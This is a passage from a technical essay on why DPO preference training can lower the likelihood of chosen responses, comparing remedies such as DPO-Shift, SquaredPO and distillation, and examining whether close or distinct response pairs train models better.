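This makes $d^+/d^-$ equal to $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, which is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range and equals 2.24 in the example. However, training then has to compute a separate gradient for every response, while ordinary DPO needs only the gradient of the whole batch. The guarantee also covers only one pair and one small step, so updates from other pairs can still lower the chosen response's probability.

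Some existing losses shift the weight in simpler ways. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the ratio of chosen to rejected weight equals the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. This helps the chosen response when the rejected one has a larger gradient because it is longer. When both have the same length, the ratio is 1, as in DPO. On TL;DR, the average log-probabilities of both responses fell under SimPO.

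Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) gives each response a separate target. In the form that Yuan and colleagues analyse, the loss is

$$\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta^{-1}\big)^2+\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)+\beta^{-1}\big)^2$$

with a very large $\beta^{-1}$. If $\beta^{-1}$ is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −208, the chosen response is 1,208 from its target and the rejected one is 792 from its own, so the ratio is about 1.5. In the TL;DR runs, the chosen response became more likely under SPPO and the rejected one less likely.

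#### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, shrink the rejected response's part of the loss by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The ratio of the weights is $1/f$. The paper's Theorem 2.1 compares one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same model. The difference in the chosen log-probability (this loss minus DPO) is proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$. The same difference in a smoothed measure of how often the model orders pairs correctly is proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$. When the first quantity is positive and the second negative, the chosen response ends up more likely than under DPO, but its margin over the rejected response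 is smaller.

To see whether this is the usual case, Yang and colleagues measured both quantities for Llama 3 8B after SFT, on the test pairs of UltraFeedback. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7%. For the other 28.6%, lowering $f$ does not help the chosen response, because pushing down the rejected response was not lowering the chosen one's probability.

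The theorem guarantees that the chosen response's log-probability ends up higher than under DPO, but it can still fall. With the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ and $f=0.9$, the chosen log-probability changes by −0.8 instead of −1, and the margin grows by 1.7 instead of 2. The chosen log-probability would rise only with $f$ below 0.5, and below 0.4 the rejected one would rise too. Yang and colleagues recommend values near 1 because they reduce the margin less. In their experiments, even $f=0.99$ visibly shifted the distribution of chosen log-probabilities upwards and left the margins almost unchanged.

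They also tried a factor above 1. With $f=1.05$, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text, probably because the model could keep lowering the loss by making both responses less likely. If both responses lose 100 in log-probability, the standard DPO loss doesn't change. With $f=1.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the same fall raises the expression inside $\sigma$ by 0.5, which lowers the loss. With $f=0.95$, it lowers the expression by 0.5, which raises the loss.

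#### Contrasting only some tokens

All these weights apply to whole responses. Since displacement in near-copies comes largely from the shared tokens, Yuan and colleagues also outline a sparse variant, which learns a score $u_i$ for each token and drops every token whose score is below a threshold $r$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_i \mathbb{1}[u_i^+\ge r]\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x,y^+_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x,y^+_{<i})}-\sum_i \mathbb{1}[u_i^-\ge r]\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x,y^-_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x,y^-_{<i})}\right)+\kappa N$$

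Here $N$ is the number of tokens kept and $\kappa$ is the penalty for each one. In practice, a steep sigmoid would replace the indicator so that gradients can train the scores. If the scores kept only the tokens that differ, the chosen response in the 100-token example with a single difference at the first position would gain 0.80 instead of losing 5.14.

However, the formula does not restrict the scores to differing tokens. They keep any token that enlarges the margin by more than the penalty for keeping it. In the 100-token example, the differing token enlarges the margin by 2.00, but a later shared token also enlarges it by 0.18, because its probability falls more in the rejected response than in the chosen one. If the penalty is too low, the scores would keep the shared tokens that cause the problem. The main text of the paper reports no experiments with the sparse or the normalized variant,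 so it is unclear how well either works in practice.

### Changing what ties the model to its reference

Fisch and colleagues address the infinite margins in the DPO loss. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the preference data, then train the language model to reproduce its reward differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)^2$$

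The loss uses the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and doesn't require a label for which response won. If the reward model scores one response 2 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin should grow by 20 and then stop.

A finite target limits how far the model has to move, but for any one pair this loss still depends only on the margin. If the rewards differ by 0.23, the outcomes (0.20, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.005) both have a distillation loss of essentially zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss solves the original RLHF objective if the training pairs cover every possible response, which would also determine the individual probabilities. Their main recipe reuses the preference data, which covers very few responses. But the loss needs no human labels, so developers could add as many pairs as they can generate and score.

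Pessimistic DPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

As the earlier identity showed, this divergence is the average fall in log-probability of the reference model's own samples, so the penalty acts directly on that fall. With on-policy data, where $a^+=g/2-K$, a smaller divergence $K$ leaves the chosen responses with a higher log-probability for the same growth $g$ in the margin. Unlike an SFT term, which would support the probability of only the chosen responses, this penalty supports the probability of everything the reference model tends to write, including the rejected responses.

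Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the chosen and rejected responses replace samples from the reference model. If the chosen response's probability is held fixed, the best margin exceeds the reference margin by a finite amount, $\beta^{-1}\log(\beta/\gamma-1)$, which is about 46 when $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.001$.

They tested these methods on preference data with a deliberate length bias. A reward model relabelled the TL;DR pairs and later judged the results. The training sets each had 30,000 pairs, and the longer summary was preferred in between 20% and 80% of them. When it was preferred half the time or less, distillation beat DPO and IPO. In those cases, the best results generally came from using five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, together with the same divergence penalty. Pessimistic DPO did not improve on distillation. The experiments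 measured summary quality, not the log-probability of chosen responses, so they support distillation as a defence against biased data but provide little evidence about displacement.

C2-DPO (Asadi et al., 2025) also adds a penalty to the DPO loss to counter displacement. Like DPOP, it has a coefficient that developers must choose.

#### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues wanted a remedy without an extra coefficient, so they replaced the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Write $t$ for a response's probability divided by its reference probability. A divergence of the kind they study sums $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,f(t)$ over responses for some function $f$, and the same derivation that gives DPO leads to

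$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+)-\beta f'(t^-)\big)$$

For KL, $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, the limit Lemma 2 places on the responses in the data. For another function, the limit is the point where that function is lowest. Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose minimum is at $t=1$, so the lemma no longer implies that these responses become less likely, though it doesn't rule that out. They prove only that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, and they leave open what would be sufficient.

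The derivative is $f'(t)=(\log t)/t$, so SquaredPO is DPO with each response's $\beta$ divided by its $t$. If a chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. Pipano and colleagues expect this stronger regularization to counteract the fall.

The two equal-loss outcomes give a different picture. The table applies several of the losses to them, with $\beta=0.1$. It includes χPO, an earlier loss from Huang and colleagues with $f'(t)=t+\log t$:

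| Loss | Before training | Chosen 0.20, rejected 0.02 | Chosen 0.05, rejected 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=1$ | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.951 |
| DPO with an SFT term, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.884 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.621 | 0.654 |
| χPO | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.565 |
| SquaredPO | 0.693 | 0.359 | 0.003 |

SquaredPO is the only loss in the table that favours the outcome in which the chosen response lost half its probability. The larger $\beta$ also applies to the rejected response, where it has a greater effect because that response's probability has fallen further.

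A more likely reason why SquaredPO limits displacement is that its loss gets close to zero quickly. With $\beta=0.01$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the loss falls to 0.01 once the rejected response has dropped to a hundredth of its reference probability, if the chosen response's probability hasn't changed. The margin has then grown by 4.6, while DPO needs it to grow by 460 to reach the same loss. After this small change, SquaredPO's updates are weak, so they do little to lower the chosen response's probability. SquaredPO also does little to raise that probability, because $(\log t)/t$ is highest at $t=e$. Once the chosen log-probability has risen by 1, raising it further increases the loss.

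The experiments fit this account. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR for four epochs (passes over the data), SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but by much less than DPO did, and the most extreme drops disappeared. Among the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, only 4.21% kept falling in every later epoch under SquaredPO, compared with 99.63% under DPO. For the smaller Qwen2 model, the shares were 1.64% and 35.57%.

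### Does a more likely chosen response mean better output?

Making the chosen response more likely helps only if that response is better than what the model would otherwise write. Yuan and colleagues mention two cases where this is plausible, when a stronger model wrote the chosen responses and when they are human demonstrations for tasks such as math and coding. They consider it unclear whether either response should become more or less likely in the original RLHF recipe, where both come from models still in training.

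Yang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, because they varied a single number, $f$, and kept the rest of the training the same. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10. A selection of the results:

| Training on UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
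| DPO-Shift, $f=0.8$ | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |

The lowest $f$ raised the chosen responses' probability most and gave the worst scores of any preference training in the table. Beyond some point, protecting the chosen response clearly hurts, because the model learns less from the contrast with the rejected one. It is harder to tell whether a little protection helps. Of 16 settings, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen. With so many settings, the best would probably beat DPO by chance even if $f$ made no difference. Llama's score also drops from 6.738 at $f = 0.9$ to 6.444 at $f = 0.95$, which suggests a good deal of noise.

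Two other results in *DPO-Shift* are weaker evidence of better output than they seem. On held-out chosen responses, perplexity was 4.5 for DPO-Shift and 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity restates the average log-probability per token, about −1.50 and −2.94 here, so this result confirms that the chosen responses are more likely but doesn't show that the output is better. DPO-Shift also won head-to-head comparisons when $f$ was near 1. But the judge was shown the reference answer from the dataset and had to consider how close each response came to it, which favours a method that stays near the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO's answers tended to be longer and less meaningful, which would be a real difference in quality.

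Pipano and colleagues compared summaries from the trained models with those from the model before preference training, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, DPO had made the model much worse, while SquaredPO had not. The three methods also rank in the order Lemma 2 suggests, since χPO's function is lowest at about 0.57, between the other two. This is the best evidence here that large falls in the chosen responses' probability go together with bad output. It doesn't establish that the falls cause it, because a loss that stops moving the model early protects it from every kind of overtraining, not just displacement.

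The first row is counterevidence, because a moderate fall in the probability of the chosen responses did no visible harm there. After one epoch, DPO had lowered that probability considerably more than SquaredPO had, yet it did about as well or slightly better. The two also scored nearly the same on general benchmarks, with 7.925 for DPO and 7.924 for SquaredPO on MT-Bench, and 29.6% and 29.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.

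SquaredPO's 51.0% also means that four epochs of training barely improved on the starting model. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for their own loss. Better settings might let the model learn more, but they might also bring back some of the displacement, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the probabilities move further before the updates fade.

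## Whether chosen and rejected responses should be close or far apart

Research on displacement favours pairs whose two responses clearly differ. Razin and colleagues restored refusals by training only on the pairs whose responses the model represented least similarly. Other researchers make the two responses as similar as they can to help with credit assignment, which means working out what made one response better. If two answers differ in length, tone, layout and one fact, the label doesn't identify which difference mattered, and DPO can widen the margin through any of them. When the fact is the only difference, DPO has little else to learn from.

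### Answers that a stronger model revised

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built close pairs by revising a model's answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, Llama counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the number but also expands several surrounding sentences.

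They built three other datasets from the same prompts for comparison. In one, Llama wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one. In another, both answers came from other models. In the last, a stronger model wrote a new answer, which always counted as better than Llama's. The table shows how close the pairs were and the largest gains on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. Llama started at about 41% on both versions.

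| Chosen and rejected responses | Distinct tokens in common | Edit distance in characters | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 |
| Two answers from other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 / +4.30 | +0.80 / +4.65 |
| Fresh answer over Llama's | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

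The revisions are the closest pairs by both measures, but they are far from near-copies. Two ordinary answers from Llama are almost as close.

With plain DPO, the revisions did no better than pairs of Llama's own answers. They gave the largest gains only with APO-zero, a loss that separately raises the likelihood of the chosen response. But APO-zero wasn't sufficient by itself, because training on the fresh answers with it made Llama worse. SFT on the revisions alone gained at most 2.70 points on the August version, so the contrast with the original answers also contributed.

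The best evidence for close pairs is the comparison between the revisions and the fresh answers. A stronger model wrote the chosen response in both datasets, yet DPO on the revisions scored 5.55 and 8.15 points higher than DPO on the fresh answers. SFT on the fresh answers gained 2.45 and 5.05 points, so they were good enough to learn from. The harm came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, which differed from them in many ways unrelated to quality. However, the revisions were also closer to what Llama would write, which could account for part of the difference.

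D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 18 passes over the data, and each of these gains comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmark itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, DPO on the revisions changed the score by −1.68 and +2.77 points, and APO-zero changed it by +2.93 and +4.39. APO-zero still ranks above DPO, but the gains are smaller.

They also tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. Early in training, DPO changed the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses much as APO-zero did. For the rest of training it behaved like APO-down, which is meant to make both responses less likely.

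The position-by-position derivation predicts a turn like this for corrected text. At first, DPO tends to raise the probability of the shared words after a correction, but it does so faster after the chosen prefix than after the rejected one. Once the words are more likely after the chosen prefix, DPO starts to lower their probability. But the same turn appeared in all four datasets, including those without corrections, so this can't be the whole explanation.

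The log-probability curves for the revisions looked very similar to those for the fresh answers, even though one dataset could improve the model and the other usually damaged it. So in this experiment, the change in the chosen response's log-probability was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality.

### Translations that people corrected

Professional translators often correct a translation system's output before a company publishes it. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) uses these corrections as preference data, with the corrected translation as the chosen response and the machine's version as the rejected one. The translator wrote the correction to improve on the machine's version, so nobody has to judge the pair afterwards.

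They used 7,000 translations from English into German and 9,290 into Russian. In the test sets, the editors made about 36 edits per 100 words in German and 17 in Russian. More than half of the Russian training examples needed no correction. In those examples, the chosen and rejected responses are identical, so the margin is always zero, and a model trained with a loss that depends only on the margin learns nothing from them.

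Berger and colleagues trained TowerBase, a multilingual language model, with IPO, the variant of DPO that has a fixed target margin. They also tried adding an SFT term and running SFT first. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that grades translations, here without a reference translation:

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on the corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
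| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| IPO with an SFT term | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

The German results did not depend on support for the chosen response, which improved IPO's score by only about 0.3 points. IPO alone made both translations less likely, but the log-probability of the corrections fell only slightly, while that of the machine translations fell further. This counts as displacement under the usual definition, but the model still translated better than before.

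For Russian, nearly all of the gain depended on SFT in some form. The untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. Two competent translations of the same sentence differ in wording, so the contrast between them couldn't teach the model to perform the task. SFT taught it the task, and adding the contrast improved the result slightly.

Berger and colleagues point out that a fixed target margin is also a problem when two translations share a long opening, because the remaining tokens have to supply the whole margin. With their setting of $\beta=0.1$, the IPO target is 5 for every pair, whether the translations differ in one word or in all of them. If they differ only in the last token, and the two options for that token started out equally likely, the model must make one about 150 times as likely as the other to reach the target.

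### Learning from the correction alone

A small correction can also teach a model without any rejected response. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as which language to reason in. An editor (a script or another language model) finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model then continues from the corrected text, and the editor makes another correction if necessary. The training loss raises the probability of only the replacement tokens, which average fewer than two per correction. A penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour on the text between corrections.

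On a benchmark of such instructions, the untrained model complied 13% of the time. SFT on the complete corrected texts raised this to 40%. Training only on the corrections in those texts raised it to 87%, and repeating the process with new errors from the improving model raised it to 97%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 64%. Accuracy on a set of olympiad math problems fell slightly, from 61% to 57% and 59% in the two versions trained only on corrections.

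This supports the simplest form of the argument for close pairs, since a few tokens held most of what the model needed to learn. Without a rejected response, nothing lowers the probability of the text that both versions share. But the violations were unusually easy to locate, and Yakovleva and colleagues left a comparison with DPO on the same corrections to future work.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

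Work on code and math provides evidence for more distinct pairs. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For code, they trained each model with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions, then with DPO on 24,248 programming problems. The chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. For each trained model, the DPO runs differed only in where the failed programs came from.

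A common practice is to use the trained model's own failures, since these seem to be the mistakes it most needs to unlearn. But failures from smaller models gave better results for every size of trained model, when Cai and colleagues averaged over four sampled solutions per problem. The table shows three sources for the 14-billion-parameter model, along with changes in log-probability on a fixed set of 512 problems:

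| Source of failed programs | Problems solved | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen loss per unit of margin growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model after SFT | 58.2% | −6.8 | −16.3 | 0.71 |
| The model before SFT | 59.6% | −8.2 | −44.4 | 0.23 |
| A 3-billion-parameter model | 62.6% | −10.2 | −63.5 | 0.19 |

After further SFT on the chosen solutions alone, the model solved 60.9%. DPO with the model's own failures as the rejected programs therefore did worse than training without them.

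The advantage depends partly on the measure. When each model wrote one solution by taking the most likely token at every step, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 68.1% to 68.6% of the problems after training on failures from smaller models, and 68.3% after training on failures from its own original version. In math, rejected answers from smaller models also usually helped, though with more exceptions.

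These results favour distinct pairs, even though such pairs did not prevent displacement. The probability of the chosen solutions fell with every source, and it fell further with the 3-billion-parameter source than with the model's own failures after SFT. Across the sources, the size of the drop had almost no correlation with the improvement in score.

In the last column of the table, however, the chosen solution lost 0.71 for each unit the margin gained with the model's own failures after SFT, almost four times as much as with the 3-billion-parameter source. This fits the first-order formulas, in which nearly aligned gradients make the margin grow slowly while the chosen response keeps becoming less likely. The total loss was smaller because the margin grew so little.

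Cai and colleagues also tried RC-DPO, which weights the chosen and rejected gradients according to the relative lengths of the two responses, much like the normalized variant that Yuan and colleagues proposed. With failures from the 3-billion-parameter model, it reduced the fall in the chosen log-probability from 10.2 to 5.9, but the share of problems solved with one solution each stayed at 64.3%.

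In this work, a failed program is close if the model being trained gives it a high probability per token after SFT, regardless of how many tokens it shares with the chosen program. Sources whose failures had higher probability gave lower scores, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97 for the four model sizes. To rule out other differences between sources, Cai and colleagues sampled eight programs per problem from each source and selected a likely or an unlikely one. They kept only problems where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. The unlikely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points.

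This result probably doesn't contradict Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing, which gives a reason to avoid improbable rejected responses. Even the least likely set of programs had an average probability of about 0.5 per token, so these programs probably contained few tokens improbable enough to cause much squeezing.

### Similar pairs as weak comparison signals

Chen and colleagues propose keeping similar pairs but learning from them differently. They call a pair similar when the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses are within 3 of each other. Removing these pairs from DPO training made little difference. Length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly for two of the four models and fell slightly for the other two.

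The ComPO method uses the similar pairs only to test small changes to the model. It makes a random change to the model's output layer and checks whether the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. It repeats this 1,600 or 1,800 times from the same starting point, then moves the weights towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed, regardless of how large each effect was.

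After DPO on the other pairs, training with ComPO on 100 pairs of similar responses raised the four models' win rates by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, one model fell from 14.2% to 10.5%. In a check on one pair, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the right direction but tiny compared with those in an ordinary DPO run.

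ComPO's gains don't show that similar pairs were harmful in DPO. For one model, ComPO reached about the same win rate whether the DPO stage had included similar pairs (27.0%) or not (27.1%). The main experiments also don't apply ComPO to clearly different pairs, so the benefit might come from the procedure rather than from the pairs' similarity.

A short calculation suggests that ComPO learns little from near-copies. To first order, a random change passes the test with probability $\varphi/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients of the two responses. The probability is 25% when the gradients are perpendicular and 7% when their cosine is 0.9. ComPO skips an update unless more than 20% of the changes pass, which requires an angle above 72 degrees. The angle for near-copies is usually much smaller, so ComPO would skip most of these pairs. It is better suited to different texts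 with similar log-probabilities.

### Three pairs and what they can teach

A pair may be a poor choice for DPO because it carries little information, or because it is informative but likely to make the chosen response less probable. When a translation needed no correction, for example, the chosen and rejected responses are identical, so their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect on training. A developer can safely drop such pairs. Dropping an informative but risky pair loses useful information, so changing the loss may be a better option. Neither token distance nor similarity inside the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair, as three made-up examples show.

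#### A sum with one wrong digit

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of 48, 36 and 19, and the chosen solution is "48 + 36 = 84, 84 + 19 = 103". The rejected solution is the same except that it ends in 104. If each digit is a token, the Hamming distance is 1. The text before each token is the same in both solutions, so the CHES score is exactly zero, near the top of the length-normalized ranking. The pair is therefore risky by both measures. But no shared text follows the wrong digit, so a DPO step directly raises the probability of the correct digit and doesn't directly change the probabilities of the earlier tokens. The remaining risk is that training on one position also affects others. The digit 4 occurs three times earlier in the solution, and lowering its probability at the end could lower it there as well.

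If the mistake is in the first line instead, the rejected solution is "48 + 36 = 74, 84 + 19 = 103". The Hamming distance is still 1 and the CHES score is probably still close to zero, but the pair is riskier because the later "84" makes sense only after the correct line. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.05. This position then adds 0.15 to the chosen solution's log-probability, in the units of the earlier derivation. If the 8 in the later "84" has a probability of 0.7 after the correct line and 0.1 after the wrong one, it subtracts 0.36 under the two-token simplification, so the chosen solution becomes less likely overall.

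How much the model can learn from the pair depends on the probabilities it already assigns. If it assigns 0.4 to the correct digit and 0.5 to the wrong one, the direct gain at that position is 1.1, and the pair corrects a real mistake. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005, the gain is only 0.015. A pair of the first kind is worth keeping, with support for the chosen response or with training on the correction alone. However, not every loss meant to prevent displacement works. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues on UltraFeedback, one such method, Cal-DPO, had a length-corrected win rate of 4.56%, less than half of DPO's.

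The number of differing tokens is also a poor guide to what a model learns from a pair. Cai and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Replacing `max(xs)` with `min(xs)` changes one token and makes the function return the smallest number. Replacing it with `max(0, max(xs))` changes more tokens, but the function still returns the largest number unless every number is negative. The pair with fewer differing tokens therefore has the stronger contrast in what the function does.

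#### Two refusals in different words

"I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'll discuss" have few tokens in common, so the Hamming distance between them doesn't reveal the risk that DPO will make the preferred one less likely. The similarity of their representations inside the model does indicate that risk, and the refusal experiment supports this.

A pair in which both responses refuse can teach a model which tone people prefer, but not when to refuse. If a developer wants more refusals, the pair carries a real risk and almost no useful information, so it is best to drop it or replace the rejected refusal with a harmful answer. The pair is informative if the developer wants politer refusals, and adding an SFT term would be a reasonable way to keep it.

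#### A good answer and an unrelated bad one

Suppose the chosen response is a clear explanation of how vaccines work and the rejected response is a cake recipe. The two texts are far apart in tokens, and their average hidden embeddings should differ too, so the pair looks safe by both measures. But it can look unsafe by the CHES score without length normalization if the recipe is much longer than the explanation.

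A pair teaches little when the model would almost never have given the rejected response. Cai and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the rejected responses, which were failed programs, with gibberish of the same length. After DPO on these pairs, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 60.9% of the problems, the same as after further SFT on the chosen solutions. DPO lowered the probability of the gibberish more than it lowered that of any real program, so a large margin between chosen and rejected responses did not show that the model had learned anything.

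But an unrelated rejected response can still be useful. When Cai and colleagues used failed programs written for other problems as rejected responses, the model solved 62.0% of problems, compared with 62.6% when the failed programs were written for the same problem. Shuffling the tokens of the unrelated programs only lowered the score to 61.7%. Much of the benefit came from contrasting good code with text made of ordinary code tokens, even if that text had nothing to do with the prompt.
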